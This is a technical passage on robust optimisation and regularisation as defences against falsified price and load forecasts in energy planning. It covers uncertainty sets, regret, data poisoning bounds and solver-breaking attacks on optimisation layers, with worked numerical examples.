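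The deterministic guarantee survives an attack. If the true parameter lies in U, the true cost is no higher than the worst-case cost the optimiser calculated, and every robust constraint holds, however the error arose. With Γ = 30, an attacker who falsifies the loads of any 30 districts by up to 0.2 MW each cannot cause an overload, provided that the other 70 forecasts are right. The operator can therefore set Γ to the number of readings an attacker could control, plus an allowance for honest error. This works only if the attacker has to alter the loads one at a time, because a single false input to a neural forecaster might change all 100 forecasts.

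Knowledge about the true parameter can make the set smaller without weakening this guarantee. Goldberg and colleagues add limits on the difference between neighbouring values because, for example, nearby climate sensors should give similar readings. An attacker can change the forecast prices but not the prices the plant will pay. If prices in successive hours never differ by more than €30, the uncertainty set can leave out every pair of prices with a larger gap, whatever the forecast shows. Limits on the forecast error are less safe because the attacker can influence that error. This application to tampering is deduced from how the set works and is not a published result.

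### Two sets applied to the attacked plant

In the example of the plant that must buy 10 MWh over two hours, the outcome depends heavily on the shape of the set. The attacker has again reversed the true prices of (40, 60) in the forecast, so an undefended plant buys everything in the second hour and pays €600 instead of €400. The results below are illustrative and follow from the robust counterpart.

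A box that allows each price to be wrong by €20 contains the true prices, but it doesn't help. The added term is €20 times the total purchase, which is €200 for every plan because the plant always buys 10 MWh. The optimiser therefore still buys everything in the second hour. The guaranteed maximum cost is €600, and the plant pays exactly that.

Now let U be a Euclidean ball of radius 28.3, which is the length of the error (20, −20). The optimiser minimises

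60z₁ + 40z₂ + 28.3 √(z₁² + z₂²)

If the plant buys everything in one hour, the worst case puts the entire error on that hour's price. Spreading the purchases reduces the damage. The robust rule chooses about (2.1, 7.9), which costs about €558 at true prices. With an honest forecast of (40, 60), the same rule chooses (7.9, 2.1), and the plant pays about €442 instead of €400. The ball therefore saves €42 when the attacker reverses the forecast prices and costs €42 when nobody attacks, so it lowers the average cost only if such attacks happen on more than half of all days.

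The ball does better against a smaller attack. The false forecast (51, 49), which also costs an undefended plant €600, has an error of Euclidean length 15.6. With a ball of that radius, the plant chooses about (4.5, 5.5) and pays €509. When the honest forecast is (40, 60), this smaller ball adds no cost. It leaves the best plan unchanged because moving a MWh to the second hour would cost €20 at forecast prices and reduce the added term by at most €15.60. The protection does cost money on days with a smaller price gap. At true prices of (45, 55), for example, an honest forecast leads to a plan that costs about €24 more than the best one. The smaller ball does nothing against the full reversal, because that false forecast also has a €20 gap.

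With a budgeted set, the plan changes more abruptly. If one price can be wrong by up to €20 and the forecast is (60, 40), every plan that buys at least half the power in the second hour has the same worst-case cost, and the solver chooses among them arbitrarily. If the limit is slightly above €20, the plant buys 5 MWh in each hour. The plan can jump because the problem is still a linear program.

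### Minimising regret instead of cost

The box was no help because its worst case is a day when both prices are high. Such a day is expensive whatever the plant does, so it says nothing about which hour to choose. Min-max regret subtracts the cost that no plan could have avoided:

minimise over z in Z: the maximum over c in U of [c·z − c·z(c)]

The expression in brackets is the decision regret. A rise of €20 in both prices adds the same amount to the cost of the chosen plan and the best plan, so the regret does not change.

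With the same box around the false forecast (60, 40), the second hour could be up to €60 per MWh cheaper than the first, or up to €20 more expensive. If the plant buys z₁ MWh in the first hour, its regret could reach €60 times z₁ if the second hour is cheaper, and €20 times (10 − z₁) if it is more expensive. The two are equal at z₁ = 2.5, where the largest possible regret is €150, compared with €200 if the plant buys everything in the second hour.

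| Rule | Plan after the attack | True cost | Plan with an honest forecast | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | (0, 10) | €600 | (10, 0) | €400 |
| Lowest worst-case cost, box of ±20 | (0, 10) | €600 | (10, 0) | €400 |
| Lowest worst-case cost, ball of radius 28.3 | (2.1, 7.9) | €558 | (7.9, 2.1) | €442 |
| Lowest worst-case regret, box of ±20 | (2.5, 7.5) | €550 | (7.5, 2.5) | €450 |
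| Steady running | (5, 5) | €500 | (5, 5) | €500 |

Minimising regret weakens the guarantee on the bill. If prices are (80, 60), the plan (2.5, 7.5) costs €650, while the plan that minimises worst-case cost never costs more than €600. A company that would fail if its power bill passed a certain level should therefore minimise worst-case cost, while one that compares itself with better-informed competitors may prefer to limit regret.

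The other drawback is that worst-case regret is harder to compute. The best plan z(c) changes with the prices, so the dual norm no longer gives the worst case directly. For a given plan, regret is a convex function of c, so its maximum over a box lies at a corner, but a box for 24 hourly prices has almost 17 million corners. Special structure can sometimes shorten the search, as it did in the case with only two hours.

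### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

The usual objection to robust optimisation is that it costs money every day to guard against a disaster that rarely happens. Bertsimas and Sim called this cost the price of robustness, which *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) defines as the performance a robust solution loses in the nominal scenario, the one the planner expects. For the two-hour plant with the larger ball, it is €42 on a bill of €400, or 10.6 per cent. The €42 is also 42 per cent of what the plant saves by following prices instead of running steadily. By comparison, a permanent mirror attack at a rate of 0.1 cost Kortmann and Cramer's industrial plants at most 7 per cent of their savings.

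The guarantee may also be of little use, because, as *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* points out, a bound on the worst-case cost becomes vacuous when that cost is very large. This is a particular danger when the decision-maker has no reliable error margin for the forecast and chooses a huge uncertainty set to be safe.

Robust constraints can be stricter than the worst individual case. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an example with two uncertain coefficients that always add up to 2, each between ½ and 1½. Every pair of coefficients allows a solution with an objective value of 1, but the robust counterpart has no solution. The coefficients appear in different constraints, and the robust counterpart requires each constraint to hold at the lowest value of its own coefficient, although the two can never be at their lowest together. Forecasts that affect many constraints at once, such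 as a day of hourly loads, could cause the same difficulty.

Defenders of the method reply that robust solutions often sacrifice little performance when this is measured. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, studied 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a well-known collection of test problems, and report that the robust solutions "nearly lose nothing in optimality". Bertsimas and colleagues compared robust portfolios of ten assets with the exact solution of a stochastic model. On the historical returns for which the stochastic model was built, the exact solution reduced the probability of a loss by at most 2 to 3 per cent compared with the robust ones. When they changed each return at random by up to 2 per cent, at least one of the robust portfolios always did better than the exact solution. The budgeted portfolio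 was rather cautious at first, but barely changed even with 5 per cent noise. Finding 600 robust portfolios took less than ten minutes, while finding eight exact solutions took more than five hours.

The performance lost to robustness also depends on the problem. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on humanitarian logistics, compares two supply networks. Avoiding a bottleneck adds little delay in the network with several good routes, but much more in the one where the only alternative is a long detour. The tutorial advises planners to calculate the loss in every case. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) makes a similar case for a related method, which protects against a set of probability distributions instead of a set of parameter values. It treats the size of the set as a way to choose a point on the trade-off between performance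 and robustness.

These replies are convincing for ordinary uncertainty but less so for an attack, because some of the robust solutions that give up little performance rely on errors cancelling out. *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* gives an example with 150 shares, the most promising of which has an expected return of 20 per cent but loses 9 per cent half the time. An investor who optimises for the worst returns within an ellipsoid of radius 1.5 buys equal amounts of all 150. The expected return falls to about 17.5 per cent, and in 3,600 simulations with independent returns the portfolio always gained at least 11 per cent.

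If an attacker had overstated every expected return by its full error margin, all 150 returns would be at their lowest values together. A calculation from the published parameters shows that the equal portfolio would then lose about 1.9 per cent. The box portfolio puts everything into the safest share and would still gain 12.7 per cent, though Ben-Tal and Nemirovski dismiss it as too conservative to be of interest. Its expected return is 15 per cent, so an investor who wants full protection gives up 5 percentage points of expected return, compared with 2.5 for the equal portfolio.

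## When a penalty term and worst-case planning are the same problem

Adding ρ‖z‖\* to a linear cost gives exactly the worst cost over a ball of possible prices. So a planner who adds ρ times some norm of the plan, even if only to get smoother schedules, is guarding against every price error whose size in the dual norm is at most ρ. The penalty weight is then a price error in euros per MWh, which the planner can compare with the error an attacker could cause. A penalty that doesn't correspond to a set of price errors may still help, but its weight is only a tuning parameter.

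When the cost is linear, a convex penalty h(z) is the worst case over some fixed set of price errors exactly when multiplying the plan z by any positive number multiplies the penalty by the same number. A worst case over a fixed set has this property because scaling z scales the largest value of u·z over the errors u by the same factor. Conversely, a standard result in convex analysis shows that any convex penalty with this property is the worst case over the set of all errors u with u·z ≤ h(z) for every z. Every norm has the property. The squared norm does not, because doubling the plan quadruples it. The distance from a reference action z0 also lacks it, although that distance is the worst case of a different quantity, the extra cost of z over z0.

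### Plain and squared norms

Many planners prefer the squared Euclidean norm because it is smooth and leads to a quadratic program. It also has a worst-case interpretation, but the attacker in it pays for larger errors instead of facing a fixed limit. Completing the square gives

λ‖z‖₂² = max over all u of [u·z − ‖u‖₂²/(4λ)]

The maximum is at u = 2λz, so the worst price error has length 2λ‖z‖₂, which depends on the plan.

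This length is also the radius at which the two penalties give the same plan. Suppose z minimises c̃·z + λ‖z‖₂² over a convex feasible set, and z is not zero. Then z also minimises c̃·z + ρ‖z‖₂ for ρ = 2λ‖z‖₂, because both penalties have the gradient 2λz at z, and in a convex problem the gradient at a plan is enough to determine whether it is optimal. The planner can calculate this radius only after solving the first problem, since ρ depends on z.

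The two-hour plant shows how much the radius can change. All figures in the table are illustrative and follow from the formulas above with λ = 2.

| Purchase | Received forecast | Plan with the squared penalty | Radius it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MWh | (51, 49) | (4.75, 5.25) | €28.3 |
| 10 MWh | (60, 40) | (2.5, 7.5) | €31.6 |
| 10 MWh | (80, 20) | (0, 10) | €40 |
| 20 MWh | (60, 40) | (7.5, 12.5) | €58.3 |

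In the last row, the plant buys twice as much at the same forecast prices, and the unchanged weight protects it against a much larger price error, although the attacker is no stronger. A plain norm with a radius of €31.6 would double the plan to (5, 15). To get the same result with the squared norm, the planner has to halve λ. A company that copies a squared-penalty weight from a small plant to a large one would therefore make the large plant far too cautious.

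The squared penalty does provide a guarantee at every error size. For any forecast error e,

true cost ≤ c̃·z + λ‖z‖₂² + ‖e‖₂²/(4λ)

For the plan (2.5, 7.5) and an error of length 31.6, this comes to €700, the same limit that the plain norm gives. At any other error length, the squared version gives a looser limit than adding ‖e‖₂‖z‖₂ to the forecast cost.

### A short proof for least squares

Not every cost is linear in the uncertain quantity. An operator may want a plant to deliver a set of outputs y, and may measure success by the size of the miss. Let A be the matrix that converts the settings z into outputs, so that the miss is r = y − Az. If the operator's figures for A are wrong by a matrix Δ, the miss becomes r − Δz. Suppose the errors have a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries) of at most ρ. Then

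max ‖r − Δz‖₂ = ‖r‖₂ + ρ‖z‖₂

The worst miss cannot be larger than the right-hand side, because ‖r − Δz‖₂ ≤ ‖r‖₂ + ‖Δz‖₂, and ‖Δz‖₂ is at most ρ‖z‖₂. It remains to find an error matrix that reaches this limit. If r and z are not zero, take

Δ = −ρ r zᵀ / (‖r‖₂‖z‖₂)

This matrix has Frobenius norm ρ, and −Δz has length ρ‖z‖₂ and points in the same direction as r, so r − Δz has length ‖r‖₂ + ρ‖z‖₂. If r is zero, −Δz can point in any direction, and if z is zero, both sides equal ‖r‖₂.

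In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) treat the case where both A and y are uncertain. If one limit covers the errors in both, y can count as an extra column of A with a setting fixed at −1, and the same proof gives a penalty of ρ√(‖z‖₂² + 1). They solve the problem with second-order cone programming, which takes about as much computation as one singular value decomposition. They also interpret their method as a form of Tikhonov regularisation, a long-established way to stabilise the answer to a least-squares problem by adding a squared norm. Their version computes the weight on that norm from the error limit, so the user doesn't have to tune it.

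### Where the equality breaks down

The proof works only if the attacker can point the damage in the same direction as the existing miss, which some uncertainty sets do not allow. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, work out when uncertainty sets do allow it for linear regression, where the coefficients β replace the settings z and the data table X replaces A.

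Their general theorem covers any loss g that is a norm (or a seminorm, which may be zero for some non-zero vectors) and any norm h. If the uncertainty set consists of all Δ with g(Δβ) ≤ λh(β) for every β, the worst loss is exactly the original loss plus λh(β). This set limits the errors Δ using g, the same function that measures the loss. More familiar limits, such as a cap on each entry of Δ, may or may not match the loss in this way. The table gives some of their cases for m records.

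| Limit on the data errors | Loss | Added term | Relation to the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm at most λ | Euclidean length of the misses | λ‖β‖₂ | Exact |
| Each column at most λ in Euclidean length | Euclidean length of the misses | λ‖β‖₁ | Exact |
| Each entry at most λ | Sum of absolute misses | mλ‖β‖₁ | Exact |
| Each entry at most λ | Largest absolute miss | λ‖β‖₁ | Exact |
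| Each entry at most λ | Euclidean length of the misses | √m λ‖β‖₁ | Upper bound |

The first two rows correspond to the standard regression methods ridge regression and the Lasso. Ridge regression therefore protects against errors anywhere in the input data, while the Lasso protects against every input series being wrong at once, each by a limited amount. Strictly, both methods square the Euclidean loss, which changes how the penalty weight relates to the size of the errors. Bertsimas and Copenhaver note that an exact result for the squared loss needs more complicated uncertainty sets.

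An example of the last row has two records, a single coefficient β = 1 and entries that can each be wrong by 1. One model has misses of (3, 4) and another has misses of (5, 0), so both have a loss of 5. The attacker can turn the first into (4, 5), with a loss of 6.40, and the second into (6, 1), with a loss of 6.08. The penalty is √2 for each model, so both have a penalised loss of 6.41. This is nearly exact for the first model but too high for the second, which is safer in the worst case. Minimising the penalised loss can therefore lead to a different choice from minimising the worst-case loss.

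Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that in this case the worst loss exceeds the original loss by at least λ‖β‖₁ and at most √m λ‖β‖₁. For a year of daily records (m = 365), the upper bound on this increase is about 19 times the lower bound. For any non-zero β, the increase is smaller than the upper bound for almost every possible vector of misses.

Even so, a planner can always find a safe penalty. For any closed and bounded set of data errors, Bertsimas and Copenhaver define the penalty as the largest possible g(Δβ) and prove that the loss plus this penalty is never below the worst case. The guarantee therefore holds even when the limit on the errors doesn't match the loss, but the resulting plan may be more cautious than necessary.

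### Costs with a flat part

The penalised problem and the worst-case problem can also differ when the loss is zero over part of its range. Support vector machines are a well-studied example. They sort records into two classes with a boundary w·x + b = 0, and a plant could use one to predict which of two hours will be cheaper. The usual training loss, the hinge loss, is zero for a record on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin and rises linearly as the record falls short of that margin.

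Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, let an adversary move the training records by a total distance of at most c, divided among them in any way. If no boundary separates the two classes perfectly, the worst total hinge loss is exactly the original loss plus c‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the dual of the norm that measures the movement. This is because every boundary then misclassifies at least one record, and the adversary can raise the loss by c‖w‖ by moving that record the full distance c in the worst direction. If a boundary does separate the classes, the adversary may use part of the distance moving a record through the zone where its loss stays at zero, so c‖w‖ is only an upper bound on the increase in loss.

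The grid operator's overload problem works the same way. Suppose that the forecast load is 10 MW below capacity, that forecast errors could add up to 6 MW, and that the operator pays only for load above capacity. The worst overload is zero, but a penalty added to the overload cost would charge for the full 6 MW. The operator would reconnect fewer customers than necessary. Placing the 6 MW margin inside the capacity constraint avoids this, because the margin then matters only when capacity is nearly exhausted. (This is a derivation for the present example and not a finding about real grids.)

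The result also depends on the adversary having a single budget for all records. If each of m records could move by c, the total movement could reach mc. Xu and colleagues note that the penalty weight could then be as large as mc, which they consider overly conservative. Against an attacker, though, the right limit depends on how many records the attacker can reach, as with the budgeted set.

Standard support vector machines penalise the squared norm. Xu and colleagues observe that this is equivalent to penalising the norm itself after a change of weight, as in the two-hour plant. The choice of norm matters more, because using a Euclidean penalty means assuming that disturbances are equally likely to be harmful in every direction. To check this assumption, they suggest splitting the training records in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other. That would show the directions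 in which honest data vary, but not those an attacker would choose.

### Wasserstein balls and poisoned data

When the uncertainty set contains probability distributions, a planner needs to measure how far apart two distributions are. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. With 100 equally weighted days of prices, an attacker limited to a Wasserstein distance of €1 could change every day's price by €1 or a single day's price by €100.

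When the cost is linear and the plan is fixed in advance, this gives the familiar penalty again. The expected cost of a plan depends only on the average price vector. Moving the distribution by ρ can move this average by at most ρ, and shifting every day's prices by the same worst-case error moves it by the full ρ. The worst expected cost over the ball is therefore the average prices times the plan, plus ρ‖z‖\*. The derivation needs no assumption about the shape of the price distribution.

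Farokhi (2020), in *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, applies the idea to a forecaster's training data. He assumes that a share β of the records comes from an attacker's distribution Q and the rest from the true distribution P. The mixture is then at most β times the distance between Q and P away from the truth. Adding an allowance for having only a finite sample gives the radius ρ of the ball. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in a record, the worst expected loss over the ball is at most

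average training loss + ρL

Training on this sum limits the model's expected loss on clean data with a stated probability. For regression with absolute errors, Farokhi takes L to be the dual norm of the coefficients. Squared loss gets steeper as the error grows, so for that case he has to assume limits on the data, and his bound contains both the norm and its square.

His formula for L accounts for false inputs but not for false outcomes. If an attacker can also change the recorded outcome, L for absolute errors and Euclidean distance becomes √(‖w‖₂² + 1), where w contains the coefficients without the constant term. The same expression appears in least squares with errors in both A and y. With this L, the bound is exact if records can move freely, because shifting every record by ρ in the direction that most increases its prediction error raises the average loss by exactly ρL. Both results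 follow from direct calculation and are not in the paper.

The radius is hard to know in practice. If 2 per cent of the records are poisoned and lie 50 units from the clean ones on average, poisoning adds 1 to the radius. But an attacker who can insert records with any values can make that distance as large as they like, so the guarantee needs a check that rejects impossible values. The radius also includes a large allowance for the finite sample. In Farokhi's formula, this allowance shrinks with the number of records raised to the power of one over the number of variables. His wine data have 11 inputs and one output, so halving the allowance would take about 4,096 times as many records.

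Farokhi tested penalised models on 1,599 red wines, 506 Boston neighbourhoods and 48,842 census records. He poisoned the data by replacing the inputs of some records with random values, setting some wine scores to the maximum of 10, and reversing the income labels of some people in the census data. The penalised models did better under poisoning in all three datasets, and on the wine data the advantage was clear once the poisoned share was large enough. Without poisoning, the penalised wine model did worse than the ordinary one. Farokhi did not search for the most damaging records in any of these attacks, so the results are weak evidence about a skilled attacker. He also measured the quality of predictions rather than decisions.

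*Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2024) uses a stricter limit, under which no record can move by more than ρ. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard for neural networks, so Wang, Gao and Xie add a term, with weight η, that discourages the adversary from concentrating on a single worst change. They let ρ and η shrink towards zero. If η shrinks much faster than ρ, the problem approaches ordinary training plus a penalty of ρ times the average dual norm of the loss gradient. If ρ shrinks much faster, the penalty is proportional to ρ²/η times the variance of the loss under small random changes.

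For a linear cost c·z, the gradient with respect to the prices is z, so the first penalty is again ρ‖z‖\*. In the second case, when a Euclidean ball limits the changes, the variance is a multiple of ‖z‖₂². The plain norm therefore corresponds to an adversary who picks the single worst error, and the squared norm to one whose errors are close to random. This is some reason to prefer the plain norm against a deliberate attack.

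A gradient penalty approximates the worst case well only for small changes. Suppose the loss is x² and x = 1, where the gradient is 2. If x can change by 0.1, the loss can rise by up to 0.21, and the penalty is 0.20. If x can change by 1, the loss can rise by up to 3, but the penalty is only 2. The penalised loss is then 3 and the worst-case loss is 4, so a planner who treated the penalised loss as a guarantee would be underprotected.

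### Penalising the weights on past records

In regression, the penalty applies to coefficients that stay fixed after training, but in data-enabled predictive control, which Coulson, Lygeros and Dörfler introduced, it applies to a vector that the controller chooses anew for each plan. The controller stores past stretches of operation as the columns of a matrix H instead of first fitting a model of the plant. Each column lists the plant's inputs and the outputs that followed. A new plan is a weighted sum of these columns, and the controller chooses the weights g. The regularised version adds a norm of g to the objective.

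The least-squares proof shows that this penalty protects against false records of how the plant behaved. Let y be the controller's target outputs and H_y the part of H that contains past outputs. If those records are wrong by a matrix with Frobenius norm at most ρ, the worst miss is exactly ‖y − H_y g‖₂ + ρ‖g‖₂.

The penalty spreads the plan over more of the past. Suppose that copying one recorded day would deliver the required output, and so would averaging four similar days. The weight vector has length 1 for the copied day and ½ for the average. If the records could be wrong by 2 MWh in the Frobenius norm, the worst miss is 2 MWh for the copied day and 1 MWh for the average. Averaging is safer unless its fit to the target is more than 1 MWh worse. These figures are illustrative and follow from the proof, not an experiment.

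The equality holds only if every entry of H_y can be wrong independently. In practice the stored stretches often overlap, so the same measurement appears in several columns, and one false reading changes all of them in the same way. A Frobenius ball then includes combinations of errors that cannot occur, and the penalty becomes an upper bound. El Ghaoui and Lebret show that robust least-squares problems with known structure of this kind, such as a matrix with constant diagonals, can still be solved exactly in polynomial time.

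A penalty on g also does not replace protection against false prices. If H_u holds the past power levels, the new power plan is z = H_u g, and a price error of at most ρ′ can add as much as ρ′‖H_u g‖\* to the bill. Two weight vectors of the same length can produce very different power plans, so a controller that faces both kinds of tampering needs both the penalty on g and the price term.

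## Penalising actions that leave their feasible range

A norm penalty charges for the whole action, but a range penalty charges only for the part that lies outside a chosen range. If one component z may run from l to u, its distance from the range is

d(z) = max(l − z, 0, z − u)

With a range of 3 to 7 MWh, a purchase of 8 MWh is 1 MWh outside and a purchase of 5 MWh has distance zero. For a closed convex set R, the distance is the length of the shortest step back into the set:

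dist(z, R) = min over y in R of ‖z − y‖

If R has a separate interval for each component and the sum norm measures the step, this distance is the sum of the component distances. The penalised problem is

minimise over z in Z: c̃·z + μ·dist(z, R)

Z contains the limits the solver still enforces, R is the range the action may leave, subject to a penalty, and μ is the penalty weight. The squared version uses a penalty of (μ/2) times the squared distance instead.

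### Exact and squared penalties

Suppose a plan z lies outside R, and y is the nearest point in R and also belongs to Z. Leaving the range can save at most

c̃·y − c̃·z ≤ ‖c̃‖\* · dist(z, R)

A plain penalty with a weight above ‖c̃‖\* therefore always exceeds any saving from leaving the feasible range. The solver returns the same plan as with a hard limit, and such a penalty is called exact.

A smaller weight is often enough. The Lagrange multiplier λ of a limit is the rate at which the lowest possible cost falls as the limit is loosened. Write the limits as g_i(z) ≤ 0, and let z\* be the best plan that respects them. Duality for linear programs says that every z in Z satisfies

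c̃·z + Σ λ_i g_i(z) ≥ c̃·z\*

Replacing each λ_i g_i(z) with μ·max(g_i(z), 0), where μ is larger than every multiplier λ_i, increases the left-hand side for any plan that breaks a limit. Any such plan therefore has a higher penalised objective value than z\*.

The squared penalty has no such threshold. Breaking a limit by v adds a penalty of (μ/2)v², which is almost zero when v is tiny, while the rest of the objective initially improves by λ per unit of violation. The solver stops where the penalty grows as fast as the rest of the objective improves, at v = λ/μ, so doubling the weight μ halves the violation but never removes it.

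### When the penalty is always zero

If the solver already enforces the feasible range, false prices cannot trigger the penalty, but a false forecast that enters the constraints can. Suppose an attacker inflates a plant's required output to 25 MWh when it can buy at most 20. A hard requirement leaves no feasible plan, while a penalty on the shortfall gives a plan that buys 20 MWh and misses the target by 5. The penalty does not detect the opposite attack, in which a grid operator receives load figures that are too low. The plan stays within the false limit, so the distance is zero and the overload appears only when the power comes on. A safety margin in the constraint helps against this attack.

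A range penalty also matters when a trained policy, such as a neural network, outputs actions directly without a solver. Penalising violations in training makes them rarer on the training data, but an attacker can search for an input that still causes one. The alternative is to correct the policy's output p when it arrives, by minimising ½‖z − p‖₂² + μ·dist(z, R) with the Euclidean distance. This moves p towards the range by at most μ. If the upper limit is 7 MWh and μ is 2, an output of 8 becomes 7, but an output of 12 becomes 10. Moving every output to the nearest point in the range avoids this weakness, and there is little reason to do anything else if the range is certain. (These cases are derivations, not published findings.)

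### Narrowing the range

Against false prices, the designer has to choose a usual range narrower than the permitted one. Suppose the plant that buys 10 MWh over two hours has a usual range of 3 to 7 MWh in each hour, and the attacker again reverses the true prices of (40, 60). Shifting 1 MWh between the hours beyond this range saves €20 at the forecast prices but takes both hours 1 MWh further outside it. A plain penalty on the summed distances charges 2μ for this shift, which exceeds the saving when μ is above €10 per MWh. The squared penalty in the table is (μ/2) times the summed squared distances, with μ = 10. All figures are illustrative.

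| Rule | Plan after the attack | True cost | Plan with an honest forecast | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, or plain penalty below €10 | (0, 10) | €600 | (10, 0) | €400 |
| Hard limit, or plain penalty above €10 | (3, 7) | €540 | (7, 3) | €460 |
| Squared penalty, μ = 10 | (2, 8) | €560 | (8, 2) | €440 |

When an attack fully reverses the forecast, each rule saves exactly as much as it costs on a day without an attack. The squared penalty does better against a smaller attack, because it lets the plan move far only when the forecast price gap is large. With true prices of (40, 60), a false forecast of (51, 49) leads to the plan (2.9, 7.1) and a bill of €542. The penalty then saves €58, but still costs only €40 on a day without an attack.

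That is also its weakness, because the attacker now gains by exaggerating the gap. A forecast of (80, 20) moves the plan all the way back to (0, 10) and raises the bill to €600. The plain penalty has the same problem, because the attacker's forecast sets the multipliers. A €60 gap raises the threshold to €30, so a weight of €15, which worked against (60, 40), fails completely. Only the hard limit still keeps the bill at €540.

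Past operation is the natural source for a usual range, but it may not give a useful one, because a plant that follows prices often runs at its extremes. This happens because solutions of linear programs lie at corners of the feasible region. The two-hour plant's past optimal plans would be (10, 0) and (0, 10), and a range that covers both is 0 to 10 MWh, which is no restriction. The designer would have to leave out the most extreme values or use records from before the plant began to follow prices.

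Narrowing the usual range may not be worthwhile in any case. Kortmann and Cramer's most flexible plant saved 8.3 per cent and their least flexible one 3.2 per cent, and the weaker attacks reduced both savings by a similar proportion. If each plant lost a fifth of its savings, the flexible one would still save 6.6 per cent and the inflexible one 2.6 per cent. Kortmann and Cramer varied the plant's capacity, not a usual range, but both act as an upper limit in the solver. On these figures, a narrow range is worthwhile only against attacks that remove most of the savings.

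### How much can a plan gain by breaking its limits?

Finding the distance to a complicated set is itself an optimisation problem, so planners usually penalise each broken limit separately. But a plan can break each limit only slightly yet be far from the feasible set. Suppose the limits are y ≤ −0.01x and y ≥ 0.01x, which meet in a sharp point at the origin. The point (1, 0) breaks each limit by 0.01 but is a full unit from the nearest permitted point. If a unit of x is worth €1, the penalty weight must be at least €50 to keep the plan inside the feasible set.

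Yan, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *A Surrogate Objective Framework for Prediction+Optimization with Soft Constraints*, work out how large the penalty weight must be in general. Their problem maximises a linear or concave quadratic function of n decision variables, and the coefficients and limits in its hard constraints cannot be negative, as is natural for weights and quantities. They prove that the gain from breaking the limits is at most a constant times the total violation, so that constant is a safe penalty weight. The table gives the constant's order of magnitude, where E is an upper limit on the Euclidean length of the objective's gradient (for a linear objective, the length of the forecast) and p is the smallest angle between an axis and another constraint's boundary.

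| Hard constraints turned into penalties | Sufficient weight grows like |
|---|---|
| Upper limits on weighted sums | E |
| The same, plus non-negative variables | n^1.5 E / sin p |
| The same, if every coefficient is 0 or 1 | n^1.5 E |
| General equalities as well | n^2.5 E / sin p |

The last row is partly empirical. Yan and colleagues could not bound an eigenvalue in the theorem in terms of n, so they estimated its growth from random examples.

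For a schedule of 24 hourly purchases, n^2.5 is about 2,800. Yan and colleagues found that real problems need much smaller weights, and used around 20 or 5√n. They suggest starting at five to ten times a rough estimate of E and raising the weight until the solution satisfies the hard constraints. That works for honest forecasts, but an attacker could send a longer forecast than any in the trial runs. To keep the guarantee, the planner has to reject forecasts longer than E and set the weight from the theorem rather than by trial and error.

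The method trains forecasters to support better decisions. A plain penalty has a kink at the limit, so the method replaces it there with a short quadratic curve when computing gradients for training. In tests on linear programs, share portfolios and electricity supply, it usually had the lowest regret. The largest gain was in electricity supply when one kind of mismatch with demand cost 100 times as much as the other. Average regret was then 20.8, compared with 79.0 for a forecaster trained on a weighted absolute error. When both kinds cost the same, ordinary training on the absolute error did better, with regret of 4.3 against 5.8. The tests show that penalties can replace hard limits without spoiling decisions, but none involved an attack, so they don't show that penalties stop tampering.

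### Inputs that leave the solver without an answer

Some systems build the optimiser into a neural network as its last layer, and the earlier layers supply the constraints as well as the costs. In *Beyond NaN*, Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022) attack the equality constraints Az = b in such a layer. Their attacker knows the whole network and looks for an input that makes the matrix A singular, or so close to singular that the solver fails because of the computer's limited precision. The solver then returns an undefined value instead of an action. They tested three attacks on an artificial assignment task with two matrix sizes, on Sudoku puzzles read from images, and on a car that sets its speed from a photographed traffic sign. The most effective attack succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of cases, even though on the driving task it could change only the picture.

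Their defence limits the condition number, which is A's largest singular value divided by its smallest and becomes infinite when A is singular. An extra layer in front of the solver works as follows:

1. It computes the singular value decomposition A = UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values.
2. If the condition number exceeds a chosen bound B, it raises every singular value below σ_max/B to exactly σ_max/B.
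3. It multiplies the matrices together again and passes the result, A′, to the solver.

A′ differs from A by at most σ_max/B in the matrix norm, and its condition number is at most B. With B set to 2, 10, 100 or 200, no attack produced an undefined value. The layer takes less time than the optimisation, whereas an earlier method that searches for the closest solvable problem solves tens or hundreds of optimisation problems for every repair. A common shortcut of adding a small multiple η of the identity matrix works only for square matrices without negative eigenvalues. If A has an eigenvalue of −η, the shortcut makes it singular.

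The defence usually didn't harm performance on clean inputs. Sudoku accuracy rose from 91 to 96 per cent with B = 10, and the average loss on the driving task fell from about 7,900 to 6.6 with B = 2, although the undefended figure varied widely between runs. The assignment task with a square matrix was an exception, as its loss rose from 4.4 to 11.5 with B = 10 and fell slightly, to 3.9, only with B = 200. Wong and colleagues conclude that tuning B avoids any trade-off, but the right value depends on the task.

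An answer from the repaired problem can still be badly wrong. Wong and colleagues prove that some solution of the original equations differs from the defended one by at most κ/B times the defended solution's length, where κ is the condition number of A. For example, if A is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.001, and b = (10, 0.01), the exact solution is (1, 10). With B = 100, the defence raises the second diagonal entry to 0.1 and the answer becomes (1, 0.1). Here κ/B is 100, so the bound is far too loose to be reassuring, and for a singular matrix it is infinite. Wong and colleagues suggest passing the estimate on so that later stages can decide whether to trust the solver. A factory could sensibly ignore the solver and run steadily when the estimate is large.

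They warn against relying on such a default in driving, where the safest action depends on the car ahead, the speed and the need to change lanes. Steady running is a much better default for an electrolysis plant because it is safe whatever the prices are.

A well-conditioned matrix doesn't keep the action in its range either. Wong and colleagues prove that changing A and b can make the optimal objective value arbitrarily large while A stays well-conditioned. The car therefore needs its separate limits on acceleration and speed, which the image cannot change. They also found solver errors that can produce answers outside the stated constraints. A final check of the action against the equipment's limits would catch these answers with almost no extra computation.

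### Letting violations grow with the error

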